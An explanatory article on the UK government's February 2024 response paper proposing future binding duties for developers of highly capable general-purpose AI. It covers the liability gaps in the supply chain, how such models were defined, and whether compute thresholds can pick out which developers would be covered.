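# The UK government's February 2024 proposal for future binding rules on highly capable general-purpose AI

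## The response paper and how it came about

On 6 February 2024, the UK's Conservative government under Rishi Sunak argued for the first time that the companies building the most powerful artificial intelligence would eventually need their own legal duties. These would apply to a small number of developers, but the government declined to introduce them yet because it thought nobody understood the risks well enough to write good law. It made this argument in *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), its formal response to a public consultation held the year before. Michelle Donelan, the Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology, presented the response paper, which her department (DSIT) had written, to Parliament. DSIT no longer exists, and other departments took over its work under the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), announced in July 2026.

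The proposal concerned developers of "highly capable general-purpose AI", meaning foundation models that do a wide variety of tasks and match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. In 2023 the government had called nearly the same class "frontier AI". A foundation model is a machine-learning model trained on very large amounts of data, which its developer or others can adapt to a wide range of tasks. Developers design, train or adapt models, while deployers use or supply an AI application to serve end users. A binding requirement is a duty imposed by law, whereas a voluntary measure is a commitment that a company makes and may drop, such as publishing a safety policy or letting the government test a model.

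### The white paper of March 2023

Ten months earlier, Donelan had presented a white paper with the same main title, the UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), dated 29 March. In Britain, a white paper sets out major policy proposals. The government chose not to write any new AI law for the time being. Donelan warned in her foreword that legislating too early could place undue burdens on businesses. The government added that rigid requirements could also slow its own response as the technology changed.

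Instead of passing a law, the government adopted a context-based approach, which would regulate how and where people use AI rather than the technology itself. In one of the white paper's examples, software that spots superficial scratches on machinery carries little risk, even in critical infrastructure such as a power station. A chatbot that sorts customer queries for an online clothes shop should not face the same rules as a similar chatbot used in medical diagnosis. Regulators that already knew each field, such as the Information Commissioner's Office for personal data or the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency for medical devices, would make these judgements. The government rejected a new AI regulator because it expected one to cause confusion and conflict with the work of existing regulators.

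To keep the regulators consistent with one another, it gave them five principles to interpret within their own fields:

- Safety, security and robustness: AI systems should work reliably and securely throughout their life, and the organisations involved should keep identifying, assessing and managing the risks.
- Appropriate transparency and explainability: the relevant people should be able to learn when, how and why an organisation uses an AI system, and to understand its decisions to a degree that matches the risk.
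- Fairness: AI systems should not undermine legal rights, discriminate unfairly or create unfair market outcomes.
- Accountability and governance: organisations should oversee the supply and use of AI effectively, with clear lines of responsibility.
- Contestability and redress: people should be able, where appropriate, to challenge an AI decision that harms them or creates a material risk of harm.

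None of this had legal force. The government expected to place regulators under a statutory duty to have "due regard" to the principles when parliamentary time allowed, but it was ready to drop that plan if regulators managed well without it. The duty would have placed no new obligation directly on AI companies.

The UK government acknowledged at the time that foundation models fitted this scheme badly. A large language model, the kind of foundation model behind chatbots, can be used in a search engine, a medical device and a legal service at once, so it was unlikely to fall within any single regulator's remit. A defect in one such model could quickly affect every product built on it. The government nonetheless called it "premature" to act on foundation models, and warned that placing too much responsibility on their developers would hamper innovation. It did suggest monitoring compute, the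 amount of calculation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), possibly through a legal duty to report models over a certain size. In the response paper, the government returned to compute as a possible way to decide which developers the law should cover.

### The consultation

The government invited comments on the white paper for 12 weeks, until 21 June 2023. It asked 33 questions, 12 with fixed answers and 21 with free-text answers. Three were about foundation models. They covered the difficulties these models would pose for regulators trying to determine legal responsibility, whether measuring compute could help to govern the models, and whether another approach would work better. Respondents could therefore ask for rules on developers, but they had no detailed proposal for such rules to comment on.

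Officials received 409 written responses, 232 through an online survey and 177 by email. After removing 50 duplicates and blanks, they had 359 to analyse. They also engaged directly with 364 people, 278 of whom attended one of 19 roundtables. The rest took part in presentations, one-to-one meetings and talks with regulators. The government put the total at more than 545 different individuals and organisations.

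The UK government's official consultation page, *AI regulation* (2023), lists large businesses, trade unions, universities, charities, regulators and members of the public among those who replied. The largest group of written responses came from businesses, trade associations and unions, and the best-represented sector was AI and digital technology. Many replies from the creative industries were identical or nearly identical and dealt mainly with copyright; officials counted them like any others. The government accepted that people who choose to respond may not represent the public, so the proportions it reported for each question are weak evidence of public opinion. The industry roundtables also gave no clear direction on how to treat developers, as participants disagreed about whether licensing foundation models would encourage responsible work or concentrate power in a few established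 companies.

### What changed during 2023

The consultation closed in June 2023, and the government published its response the following February. Much of the pressure for rules on developers came from outside the consultation. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman 2025), a history of British AI policy from the Centre for the Governance of AI, begins its account of that pressure with ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI released in November 2022. By early 2023 it had 100 million monthly users. At about the time of the white paper, the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training models larger than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. In May the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. All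 three met Sunak that month.

Members of Parliament and peers also criticised the white paper. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, predicted "toothless exhortation" by sectoral regulators and a complete failure to regulate AI development where no regulator existed. The government itself made a point similar to his second one in February 2024.

Sunak's government had put £100 million into a taskforce meant largely to give Britain its own capability in foundation models. In June 2023 he announced an international summit on AI safety, and the government refocused the taskforce on safety under a new head, Ian Hogarth. Hogarth was a technology entrepreneur who had written that regulation might be warranted.

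Sunak set out his position on regulation at the Royal Society on 26 October, a week before the summit. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) argued that the only people testing the safety of AI were the organisations developing it. He said that they did not always understand what their models might become capable of, that they had an incentive to compete, and that the country should not rely on them "marking their own homework". He still declared that Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate". He cited a presumption in favour of innovation and asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something "we don't yet fully understand". The government would build the expertise to test models itself, in a new AI Safety Institute.

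Of these reasons, the presumption in favour of innovation can last indefinitely, but ignorance may lessen, and Sunak was founding an institute to reduce it. The government kept both reasons in the response paper, but wrote that every country would need to legislate once understanding of the risks had "matured". Sunak had made no such forecast in his speech. Ritchie and colleagues read the speech as expressing a desire to regulate the underlying technology as well as its uses. That reading is generous, since Sunak promised testing and international cooperation but never committed to a law.

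The AI Safety Summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed to the Bletchley Declaration, a voluntary statement of shared concern about the most powerful AI systems. Some governments and companies also made a voluntary agreement that states should help test the next generation of models, both before release (pre-deployment testing) and after it. Before the summit, Donelan had asked seven leading AI companies to publish their safety policies, and all seven did.

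The AI Safety Institute, which grew out of the taskforce, had three jobs: evaluating advanced models, researching how to make them safe, and passing information between governments, companies, academics and the public. It was not a regulator, and it depended on pledges from the leading companies of priority access to their models. If it found a dangerous capability, its main recourse was to raise the matter with the developer and other parts of government. The UK government also ruled out certifying any system as "safe", because it doubted that the available techniques could support such a verdict. Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government that took office in July 2024, renamed the institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Kyle (2025) told the chair of the Commons science committee that the new name better reflected its focus on risks with security implications,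 such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and fraud.

Other governments had meanwhile begun to impose duties on developers. At the time of the summit, President Joe Biden signed an executive order that required American developers of systems more powerful than any existing ones to report their training runs and safety tests. EU legislators were adding rules for general-purpose models to their AI Act, with stricter rules for a category they initially defined as models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. In Britain, Kyle, then in opposition, responded to the Bletchley Declaration by calling for binding requirements on the companies developing powerful AI. By the winter, the government had to explain why it would still rely on companies' promises and how long it would do so.

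### The paper of February 2024

The government gave its answer in a command paper, CP 1019. A minister lays such a paper before Parliament, nominally by command of the monarch. Erskine May's *Command Papers*, part of the standard guide to parliamentary procedure, says these are generally papers that the government thinks will interest Parliament but that no statute requires it to present. They often contain statements of policy or proposals for legislation. The National Archives' *Types of parliamentary paper* lists responses to consultations among the usual examples. A command paper is not an Act and creates no legal duty, so publication did not change AI developers' obligations, and a future government could drop the policy without repealing anything.

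The paper's most immediate demand was only a request that regulators publish their approaches to AI by 30 April 2024. The government had written to 13 regulators, including the communications regulator Ofcom, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Bank of England, and it made the same request of the Office for Product Safety and Standards. The government still saw no need to put the five principles into law, but it promised to keep the question under review.

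Most of the response paper concerns this wider scheme and more than £100 million of spending, including £80 million for nine research hubs and £10 million to help regulators develop their AI expertise. In her written statement to the Commons that day, Donelan (2024) repeated that the challenges of AI would ultimately require legislation across jurisdictions, but that legislating too soon could stifle innovation and burden businesses. She described the thinking on developers as "early".

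That thinking takes up section 5.2, about ten pages (paragraphs 57 to 79). Most of its early paragraphs explain why a system built around the uses of AI had trouble reaching the companies that make the models. In the section, the UK government sketched a dynamic threshold for legal duties, meaning a cut-off that officials could change quickly as AI advanced. It suggested setting the first thresholds by compute together with capability benchmarking, which means testing what a model can do in chosen areas of risk. It listed some duties that developers might face and raised the question of controls on open release, where developers publish a model for anyone to download, run and change. It named conditions that would have to hold before it legislated, and closed with a page of unanswered questions. The section contains no draft clauses, named regulator or date.

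## Why the government said existing law missed the developers

For the large majority of AI systems, the UK government still thought regulators should look at how people use the technology, because the risk depends on where and how they use it. It made an exception for highly capable general-purpose AI, but did not present new duties for developers as a retreat from the white paper.

The government's argument rested partly on how widely a single general-purpose model can be used. It had already warned in the white paper that a defect in one foundation model could affect every product built on it. In February 2024 it gave the hypothetical example of a biased model used in automated processes in both healthcare and recruitment. If the companies involved failed to notice or correct the bias, the same model could cause discrimination against both patients and job applicants.

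The government recognised, as it had in 2023, that this source of risk did not fit within any single regulator's remit. In the response paper, it added that many regulators could struggle to enforce existing rules against the companies that design and train the most powerful models, and that it was not always clear how those rules applied to the models' risks.

Regulators and courts usually apply existing rules to the organisations that deploy AI rather than to its developers. The government doubted that deployers could always identify, assess or reduce the risks. A hospital can stop using a faulty diagnostic tool, but it can rarely inspect or retrain the underlying model. Developers can reduce some risks while designing and training a model. The government had said in the white paper that legal responsibility should sit with whoever was best able to reduce the risk, and it now found that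 existing law did not put it there. Developers of highly capable general-purpose AI faced "the least clear legal responsibilities", and their systems had the least regulatory coverage while posing some of the greatest potential risks.

The government concluded that its context-based approach might miss significant risks and leave developers of highly capable general-purpose AI unaccountable. New duties would fill this gap, while existing regulators would continue to set the rules for how AI is used. The law firm Cooley read the plan the same way. The government added that it might eventually have to consider other companies in the supply chain, such as data suppliers and cloud hosts.

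This argument combines a problem of regulation with a problem of liability. A regulator may be unable to prevent harm if it cannot act against the developer, whereas a victim may still get compensation from another company if a court cannot hold the developer liable. The government's one worked example was mostly about liability.

### The case of Count Your Pennies

In a fictional example, the accountancy firm Count Your Pennies Ltd buys an off-the-shelf recruitment tool from Quantum Talent Technologies, a UK company. The tool automatically shortlists applicants from their application forms. It rejects Ms Smith, who is clearly suitable for the job. She asks why, gets an unsatisfactory answer from the recruiting manager and brings a discrimination claim. An investigation shows that the tool discriminates. Quantum had built it on a powerful foundation model from a company outside the UK, and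 the training data included biased historic employment records.

Under equality law, liability would normally fall on Count Your Pennies, the last company in the chain, although it built neither the tool nor the model. The UK government said Quantum might also be liable, but only if it had an "agency" relationship under equality law, which broadly means acting on the other firm's behalf, or a contract obliging it to comply with that law. The government described no way to hold the company that made the model liable under equality law.

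A negligence claim could be brought against companies further up the supply chain. The claimant would have to show that a company owed a duty of care and breached it, causing foreseeable damage. The government did not say whether Ms Smith could show this against Quantum or the model's developer. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) could act under data protection law against any relevant data controller (an organisation that decides why and how to use personal data) that had handled the applicants' data unfairly or unlawfully. The government's example of a controller was again Count Your Pennies. The government noted that some laws apply only to companies based in the UK, so those laws would not cover the foreign developer.

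Ms Smith can still win her claim against Count Your Pennies, but the government worried that the fault might persist because the companies able to correct it would not be the ones paying for it. Firms like Count Your Pennies may also decide that AI is too risky to buy, and the government titled the case "Liability as a barrier to AI adoption in the UK".

The example is a rather weak argument for duties on model developers. Quantum chose the model for a recruitment tool and could have tested its shortlists for bias before selling it. The example therefore supports making Quantum liable at least as strongly as making the foreign developer liable, and Parliament could make Quantum liable by amending equality law, without special rules for powerful AI. New British duties would not bind the foreign developer either unless they applied abroad, and the government said only that it would keep assessing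 the need for "extraterritorial reach".

The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the body that reviews the law of England and Wales, describes a healthcare provider that hires a contractor to turn a foundation model into a diagnostic system. The contractor trains the model further on medical data, which a specialist company helps to prepare. The provider probably owes its patients a duty of care, but an injured patient may struggle to prove negligence if the provider used the system as intended and otherwise acted reasonably. It is unclear whether the data company, the software company or the foundation model's developer owes the patient any duty. The patient might then be unable to sue anyone successfully, which the Law Commission calls a "liability gap". It did not assume that such gaps would be common or always wrong, since the law already leaves some harms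 without compensation.

### What respondents said about legal responsibility

The consultation had asked whether applying the five principles through existing law would allocate legal responsibility for AI fairly and effectively. In its main summary, the UK government reported that a majority disagreed. In the annex, it said more softly that most respondents "either disagreed or neither agreed nor disagreed" and that some somewhat agreed. Both statements can be true, but the government gave no exact figures for this question, so readers cannot tell how many of those respondents were undecided.

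About a quarter of those who answered the question on improvements wanted new legislation or new powers for regulators, and a few of these suggested licensing. Others preferred to clarify responsibility under existing law, with guidance from regulators. Many wanted each organisation to have a person legally responsible for AI, and some compared this role to the data protection officers who oversee compliance with privacy law. Respondents disagreed about who in the supply chain should be liable.

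When the government asked what difficulties regulators would face in applying the principles, respondents' most common worry was coordination and consistency between regulators and sectors, which nearly half mentioned. Just over a quarter said it was unclear who would be liable for AI-related risks. The government also asked businesses how they managed those risks, and nearly half of the organisations that replied said they already carried out risk assessments. Many pointed out that they had to comply with product safety and data protection law, and warned the government against duplicating it. Some thought companies had developed so many different assessment processes because the government had offered no overall guidance.

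Another question was about the difficulties that foundation models would create for regulators trying to establish legal responsibility. Nearly a quarter of respondents stressed that these models make responsibility hard to determine, and some described hypothetical cases in which both the developer and a company further down the chain were at fault. They also said that the developer understands the model, while the deployer knows how people are using it. Around a fifth had concerns about training data, including its quality and whether developers had obtained it lawfully.

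These answers support the government's claim that responsibility was unclear, but give much less support to its further argument that the law should place more of it on developers. The government accepted that there was "no easy answer" to how legal responsibility should be allocated. The law firm Travers Smith complained in *The UK's approach to AI regulation* that the government "skates over the issue of liability again".

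### The powers regulators already had

The government acknowledged in a footnote that some regulators could already enforce the law against developers, and gave three examples. The ICO had used data protection law against organisations whose AI systems processed personal data. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) had found in its initial review of foundation models that both developers and deployers are accountable under competition and consumer law. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) can require manufacturers to remove unsafe medical devices from the market, and serious breaches can lead to criminal prosecution.

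These powers are considerable, but they are weaker evidence against the government's argument than they may seem. The ICO example concerned organisations using AI, and data protection law applies to a developer only when it handles personal data. The MHRA's powers cover the manufacturer of a device, which may not be the company that developed the model inside it. The CMA can act directly against a developer, but only for unfair competition or mistreating consumers. None of the three had a general responsibility for checking whether a model could, for example, help someone carry out a cyber-attack.

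A better objection is that regulators may have struggled more from a lack of staff and expertise than from a lack of law. The consultation had asked regulators what support they would need to apply the principles. Over a quarter of those that answered asked for more technical expertise, and only two said the scope of their existing remits and powers over AI was unclear. Travers Smith also cited a recent House of Lords committee report, which had found that several regulators, including the CMA and Ofcom, had no dedicated AI governance staff. Regulators asked about support were likely to request resources, so their answers do not prove that their powers were sufficient. However, the answers do suggest that money, which the government was already providing, could solve part of the problem without new legislation.

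The government had not finished checking how large the gap was. It called its analysis "initial", promised to review regulators' powers with the departments concerned, and said it would keep examining how far existing laws could reach developers through the supply chain. It cited no real case in which a regulator had tried to act against a model developer and failed. Pinsent Masons' *AI adoption linked to risk understanding and regulation* later reported the "early findings" of the government's review of liability. The government said that gaps in the law made it harder to hold developers to account and might be exposing business users to risks they did not fully understand.

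### Whether developers can foresee the harm

Respondents disagreed about whether developers were the right people to deal with the risks. Some thought the few companies with market power in foundation models were best placed to do so, while others argued that developers have a limited view of what might go wrong in a particular application. At the industry roundtables, some participants warned the government that making open-source developers legally responsible for downstream applications would severely limit innovation, because these developers could not account for every use of their code. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (2023) had suggested that policymakers should consider how developers release a system when deciding who is responsible for harm.

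The objection is convincing against making developers pay for all harm their models contribute to, but much less convincing against requiring them to examine the model itself. A developer may not foresee that an accountancy firm will use its model to shortlist job applicants, but it can test whether the model treats men and women differently. The government said it was considering measures for the design, training and development of models, which are stages that developers control. It also noted that developers do not always know what a model can do before they test it, which is a reason to require tests.

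Foreseeability also matters in court. Judges have moved liability up a supply chain before. In Donoghue v Stevenson, a Scottish case of 1932, the House of Lords held that a manufacturer could owe a duty of care to the consumer. The Law Commission cites the case as evidence that complicated supply chains are not unique to AI. In the 1980s European countries went further and introduced product liability rules that can make producers pay for defective products without proof of negligence. But in Britain these rules generally cover AI only when it is part of a physical product, and the Law Commission is reviewing how they should treat software sold by itself.

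*Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a July 2026 legal statement by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, analysed how the courts would deal with accidental harm from AI. They wrote it for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which the Ministry of Justice backs. The statement is not law, but English judges have adopted the taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts, as Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified* points out. Lavy, who chaired the drafting committee, said English law could provide remedies for AI harms without a new liability regime.

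The details of that statement mostly support what the government said in 2024, although the two seem to conflict. According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, which summarises the statement, foundation model developers are unlikely to owe a duty of care for harm from unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses of their models. A claimant may find it hard to show that the developer could have foreseen a particular use when so many are possible. Application developers and deployers may end up in a "squeezed middle", liable to their customers but unable to recover the money from the model's developer, much as Count Your Pennies might be. The taskforce was also considering who pays after harm has occurred, whereas the government wanted to prevent it. The Ada Lovelace Institute took a bleaker view of the law on AI assistants. It concluded that the law in England and Wales gives "no meaningful protection"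 against harm from them, according to MLex's *UK law inadequate for protection against advanced AI assistants, study finds*.

Developers are even less likely to be liable when somebody deliberately misuses a model. Legal IT Insider reports that, in the taskforce's view, an independent wrongdoer breaks the chain of causation, so the developer is not liable. A&O Shearman describes a possible exception for a developer that creates a "source of danger" by releasing a model without suitable safeguards when it knows that people could misuse it to cause certain kinds of harm. The taskforce expects such cases to be rare, and the more general-purpose the system, the more extreme the circumstances would have to be for the exception to apply. The government argued in 2024 that risk may increase when a highly capable system is general-purpose. If the taskforce and the government are both right, developers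 are least likely to be liable for misuse of the models that most worried the government.

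## Which AI systems and developers would have been covered

The UK government wanted to regulate "the small number of developers of the most powerful general-purpose systems", but did not name them. It defined highly capable general-purpose AI as foundation models that could handle "a wide variety of tasks" and "match or exceed" the abilities of "today's most advanced models".

The definition required a foundation model, so it would have excluded software built for one job, such as a chess engine or a conventional fraud detector. It would also have excluded equally powerful systems that worked differently. The government acknowledged that another technology could underpin highly capable AI, then or in the future, but kept the requirement.

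"A wide variety of tasks" is harder to interpret, because the government neither listed tasks nor set a minimum number. It expected these models to vary from novice to expert level, with some outperforming humans at a range of tasks. A model could presumably qualify even if it did many things badly.

The government described the developers as organisations that invest large amounts of resource in designing, building and pre-training the most capable models. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns from a vast body of general data. Quantum Talent Technologies, the fictional maker of the recruitment tool, would have escaped the new duties because another company had pre-trained its model. A company that took a powerful open model and trained it further to carry out cyber-attacks would, on the face of it, have escaped them too. Such fine-tuning typically takes less than 1%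 of the compute used in pre-training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), so the company would also not need to invest large resources.

The rules were to apply throughout the UK, subject to existing exemptions for areas such as defence and national security.

### Frontier AI, narrow AI and agents

The older term, "frontier AI", differed only slightly in meaning, and the difference seems to matter little. The government's glossary did not limit frontier AI to foundation models, but elsewhere the response paper defined it as a kind of highly capable general-purpose AI.

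The government treated highly capable narrow AI as a separate category. These are foundation models that match or exceed the most advanced models at a narrow set of tasks, usually within one field such as biology, where they generally outperform humans. The government put off considering rules for their developers because a specialised system was more likely to be within an existing regulator's remit than a general-purpose model, which no single regulator clearly covered. It accepted that narrow systems with dangerous capabilities might need different measures, and promised to gather evidence.

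This reasoning works for a model that reads medical scans, which the MHRA can regulate as a medical device. It works much less well for one of the government's own examples of misuse, in which someone uses a drug-discovery model to create harmful compounds. A medicines regulator assesses products that companies submit for approval, and someone making a harmful compound would not submit it. By contrast, President Biden's 2023 executive order set a general reporting threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP but a threshold a thousand times lower, 10<sup>23</sup>, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

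The government also treated AI agents as a separate category. These systems can complete long tasks with many steps, using tools such as the internet, coding environments and narrow AI models. It proposed no separate duties for them. An agent usually consists of a general-purpose model and software that lets the model use tools, so the developer of the underlying model could have been covered anyway. A different company that turned the model into an agent probably would not have been covered, even if its software made the model much more dangerous.

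### What counts as today's most advanced model

The word "today's" could set the standard at the best models of February 2024 or at the best models when officials apply the rules. The government wanted thresholds that keep up with AI, which suggests the second reading, but it did not say which it meant.

The choice of standard makes a large difference. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks (standard tests) into a single scale of capability. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 1.60 on this scale, and GPT-5, at its high setting, scored 2.65. GPT-4o mini, a small, cheap model that OpenAI released five months after the response paper, scored 1.66. If GPT-4 had fixed the standard, GPT-4o mini would have met it, and the government could not have limited the rules to a small number of developers for long.

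A moving standard avoids that problem but creates others. Ho and colleagues estimated that the best models were improving by about 0.55 units a year and that the top ten were within about 0.2 units of one another, a gap of between four and five months at that rate. The government did not say whether a model four months behind the leader still "matches" it, and several companies' duties could have depended on the answer.

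The proposal did not say whether a model would still be covered once better ones overtook it. OpenAI would have remained covered because it kept building newer models, but a company that built one leading model and then stopped might no longer have been covered, even if millions of people still used the model and it was no safer than before. One argument for dropping older models is that duties on the original developer may not prevent much once other models can do the same things. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, expects any frontier capability to be widely available in less than a year, including in open models that run on a personal computer.

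EU legislators had used nearly the same words as the UK to define "high-impact capabilities" in the AI Act. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) quotes their definition, which also includes the phrase "match or exceed" and takes the leading general-purpose models as its standard. But the Act also sets a numerical threshold, presuming that any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP has such capabilities. The European Commission can classify other models on different evidence.

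### Dynamic thresholds and the two proxies

The British government gave no figures for its dynamic thresholds. It suggested that the first ones could be based on forecasts of capability that used both compute and capability benchmarking. It thought the two together could predict capabilities "reasonably well", at least for now, though there might need to be several thresholds.

Ideally, the government wanted to base the rules on what a model can do and the risks that follow. But some controls might need to apply before the developer has trained and tested the model, when officials would need a measurable proxy for its capability.

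Compute suits this purpose because developers have to plan it before training starts. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) lists other reasons it became a popular proxy: governments can count it, detect it and deny people access to it, and only a few companies make the necessary chips. More compute had also produced better models fairly predictably.

Benchmarking a model's capabilities in areas such as cyber-attacks or biology is closer to measuring what the government cared about, but the model has to exist first. Officials would have to test the developer's previous model and extrapolate before a training run, or require tests at intervals during training. The government did not explain how its forecasts would work.

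The proposal also listed, as an unanswered question, how to combine the two proxies in a "compound threshold". If a model had to exceed both limits, a dangerous model trained with little compute would not be covered. If exceeding either limit were enough, that model would be covered, but finding it would require testing a great many models. A third design would use compute to decide which models to test, and the test results to decide which developers have duties. *Beyond Training* (2026) supports using compute in roughly this way, as a first screen.

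When the consultation asked about compute, half of respondents called it an inadequate proxy, and many of them argued that technical change would soon make any threshold out of date. Nearly half somewhat agreed that compute would be useful, alongside other measures, for deciding which models should meet certain requirements. These views can be compatible, since a measure may be inadequate by itself but useful with others. A few respondents thought compute could help to capture the environmental impact of different models. The government's main summary reported only the critical half, and the other responses appeared in an annex. The government agreed that compute was imperfect and promised "limited and careful use" of proxies.

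Europe's experience raises doubts about how dynamic a threshold can be. The Commission can change the 10<sup>25</sup> compute threshold by itself through secondary legislation (a delegated act). By July 2025 France and Germany were pushing for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report, and other experts also supported revising it. By April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to an update, according to Bertuzzi (2026) in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*. The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, but the summary in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists no change to the threshold. The power to act quickly is evidently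 not enough, since every change to the threshold adds or removes some company's duties, and companies and governments will argue over it.

### Working out which models cross a line

Anyone who knows a model's size and the amount of data used to train it can estimate its training compute:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words and word fragments it learns from. For each token, training takes about six calculations per parameter, of which about two are for making a prediction and about four are for working out how to correct it. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, used this rule for all 809 models in their study.

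Meta's Llama 3 70B has 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. Multiplying these two numbers by each other and by 6 gives an estimate of 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP for its training compute. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Estimated compute (FLOP) | EU line (10<sup>25</sup>) | Former US line (10<sup>26</sup>) |
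|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> | Below | Below |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 49 billion | 32 trillion | 9.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> | Just below | Below |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> | Above | Below |

The US threshold comes from President Biden's executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. None of the three models reaches it, but xAI's Grok 4 does, at about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Epoch AI lists Grok 4's training run as the largest known.

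DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese model released in 2026, shows how much can depend on the counting rules. It has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion of them for any one token, according to The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage*. Only those 49 billion should count, because the unused parameters add no computation for that token. Counting all of them would put the model at about 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, above both thresholds. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard* gives the training data as more than 32 trillion tokens. About 34 trillion would take the model over the EU threshold, as might the extra training that developers usually do after pre-training. Epoch AI puts GPT-4, a far weaker model from 2023, at 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, about twice the EU threshold.

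Outsiders often cannot calculate how much compute was used to train a model, because companies do not publish the figures. Epoch AI identified 33 models that had probably used at least 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and another 22 that might have. For many of these, it estimated compute from benchmark scores. When it tested that method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. The method put Llama 3 70B at 2.0 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, above the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup>, when the actual figure was below it. British officials would have needed the actual figures from developers, perhaps through the reporting duty the government had suggested in its white paper.

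### How many developers a threshold would catch

In February 2024, a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP would have covered only a handful of models, about what the government wanted, but the number would have grown. By April 2025 there were about 30 models above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and 2 above 10<sup>26</sup>. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts 103 to 306 models above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and 45 to 148 above 10<sup>26</sup> by the end of 2028, based on projections of total training compute and how developers will divide it among larger and smaller models. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects over 200 models above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP by 2030.

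Kumar and Manning also considered a threshold that moves automatically, covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. Their median forecast was that it would cover 14 to 16 new models each year from 2025 to 2028. The number of developers would be smaller, since one company often releases several models.

This is probably closest to what the government described. It keeps the group small, follows the best models and does not require a minister to choose a new number every year. But one company could free its competitors from the rules by training a model more than ten times larger than theirs, even though their models would be no less dangerous.

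### How well compute still predicts capability

For the best models, compute remained a good guide to capability until at least early 2025. Mertens and colleagues compared scores on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, for models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They separated the effect of compute from the effects of release date and developer. A tenfold increase in compute roughly doubled the odds of a correct answer, and compute explained 80–90% of the performance of the leading models. The best model at the end of the period used nearly 5,000 times as much compute as the best one at the start.

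Compute predicted scores much less well below the frontier. Across all 809 models, it explained only 32% of the differences in scores. Even within one company, the most efficient tenth of models and the least efficient tenth differed 41-fold in how efficiently they used compute. The compute needed to reach one fairly low score fell 50-fold among the main developers during the period, or almost 8,000-fold with smaller developers included.

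These findings suit a relative definition fairly well. The government could use compute to identify most developers of the most advanced models, but each year a fixed compute threshold would miss more of the models that can help someone make a weapon. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate, based on 231 language models, that the pre-training compute needed for a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a capability that took 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in February 2024 would have needed only 10<sup>24</sup> by the summer of 2026. The true halving time could plausibly be anywhere from 4.5 to 14.3 months.

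The compute used in the largest training runs has also been growing, by about five times a year according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). A fixed compute threshold therefore catches more and more models that are no longer exceptional, while missing smaller ones whose capabilities would once have been exceptional.

Since late 2024, training compute has become a less reliable guide to capability, even among frontier models. OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 was better at many tasks, such as coding and search. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to new methods of post-training, the stage after pre-training, which taught models to reason at length before answering. By its rough estimate, these methods let a developer reach the same performance with a tenth of the pre-training compute.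 Epoch AI thought this was a temporary exception and expected GPT-6 to need more compute than GPT-5.

Reasoning at length also moves some computation from training to use. A model that generates many answers and picks the best, or works through a problem in more steps, can do more than its training compute would predict. *Beyond Training* suggests that a capability requiring 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP of training in a model that answers in a single pass might require only 10<sup>24</sup> in one that does this extra work. None of the compute thresholds it surveys imposes a duty based on computation during use. The British government did not mention such computation either, and defined its proxy as the compute used "to train the model".

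A compute threshold could also miss models made by distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one. The small model acquires much of the large one's ability without as large a training run. Epoch AI asks whether the small model's training compute should include the compute used to train the large one. If it doesn't, a company could build a very large model, keep it private, and release a distilled version that falls below the threshold.

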